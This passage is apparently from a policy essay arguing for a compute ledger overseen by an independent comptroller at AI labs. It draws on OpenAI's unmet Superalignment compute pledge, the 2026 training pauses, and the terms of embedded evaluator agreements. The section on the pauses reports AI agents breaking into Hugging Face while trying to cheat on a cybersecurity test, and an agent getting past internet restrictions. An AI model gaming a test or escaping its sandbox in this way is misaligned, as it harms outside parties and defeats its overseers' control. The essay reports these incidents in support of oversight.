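A rough calculation shows how wide the gap is between training a model and running it. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make it up) for each token (a word or part of one) it processes. A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token therefore needs about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations to produce 10 million tokens, or several million words.

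At the training speed assumed above, that is about 14 chip-hours. Chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train models, so the real figure might be 140. The GPT-4-sized training run would still take 125,000 times as much. An executive could get millions of words of advice on hacking or political strategy using less than a thousandth of the threshold. Fine-tuning a finished model can also take little compute, as the Llama 2 case showed.

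A compute ledger would be better at detecting the large AI workforce in Forethought's scenarios. On the same assumptions, 10,000 copies of the model, each producing 100 tokens a second, would occupy about 50,000 chips, a quarter of the cluster, and a comptroller would almost certainly notice. Smaller misuse calls for the logs and access rules that both 2025 proposals recommend, because reviewers need to know who used a model and what they asked it to do.

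### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that about six people familiar with the team's work said it never got close to that amount. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned.

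The pledge specified a purpose and an amount but not how to spread that amount over time. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI had never told the team how to calculate the amount, and gave several possible readings. The table applies these readings to an imaginary company whose secured compute supplies 100 million chip-hours a year.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1, million chip-hours | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
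|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 percent every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 percent for three years, then the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 |

The first year's share could therefore vary by a factor of 20. Tech Brew, summarizing a 2026 investigation by The New Yorker, reports that the team got about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. On the most generous reading, OpenAI could have supplied that little for ten months and still claimed to be on schedule. But it disbanded the team in the first year, which it is unlikely to have done if it meant to deliver most of the compute in the fourth.

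OpenAI already had some of the procedures a ledger would need. It set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings. The Superalignment team's requests routinely failed. Kahn's sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. The leadership that had made the pledge therefore also controlled the budget and the exceptions to it.

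The team's standing inside the company also seems to have mattered. Five sources said its problems got worse after November 2023, when the board, including team co-leader Ilya Sutskever, voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman and then had to take him back. Another source said the team had struggled for compute from the start.

With a ledger, the team would have had a stated number of chip-hours each quarter, and executives would have needed outside consent to take away a large part of them. The public would also have had better evidence, because an independent comptroller could have shown in one table how much compute the team received. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, and his sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Jan Leike, the team's other leader, confirmed publicly only that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

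### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported in August that OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning, or training through trial and reward, for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28. After an agent got past internet restrictions on September 20, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models, according to the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organizations during tests, wrote in August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

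The companies announced these pauses as their own decisions and set their own conditions for resuming. The delays put them at a disadvantage in a competitive market, which is some reason to believe the pauses were genuine, but outsiders had little other evidence.

OpenAI's nonprofit parent has a Safety and Security Committee that can require measures up to halting a model's release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had delayed releases. Customers can see whether a model has been released, but checking whether a training run has been paused would require the cluster's records of which jobs were running. With those records, a comptroller could confirm that the paused run's chip-hours had fallen to zero and find out which projects had received the chips instead.

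### What embedded evaluators can see

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies worried about trade secrets, which can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risks. OpenAI told Reuters it did not want approval rights over whole reports, and Anthropic said the claim did not fairly describe all of its discussions.

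Anthropic then gave broad access to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. In November OpenAI signed narrower agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Evaluators at OpenAI |
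|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people with company hardware and office space | Short pilots, such as six Apollo staff for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk assessment teams have | Material agreed for each project, such as unfinished models, training data and monitoring records |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No access to Slack, the staff messaging system, and limits on whom they can talk to |
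| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings | Varies: Apollo will publish two reports, while Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions without revealing the redacted material. At OpenAI, Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

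thezvi welcomes OpenAI's agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's September pledge of access like an employee's. None of the four organizations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made similar objections. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had helped write *AI Behind Closed Doors*. He said that auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised.

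Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic named Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, and will pay for the work. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, published by Tom's Guide, reports that Accenture also runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. By comparison, DoD does not choose or pay GAO.

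The known details of these arrangements mainly concern the models and their training, not how executives allocate the chips. METR might be able to see Anthropic's compute budgets if the company's risk assessment teams can. METR's assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run, so METR could learn a lot about that run without learning what the rest of the cluster was used for.

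Adding compute records to the evaluators' access would be fairly easy. Researchers told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that tests often cannot predict how a model will behave in the real world, but checking a compute budget doesn't require such a prediction. An evaluator could start with a quarterly statement of the chip-hours each project was allocated and used, then check a sample of the entries against the cluster's records.
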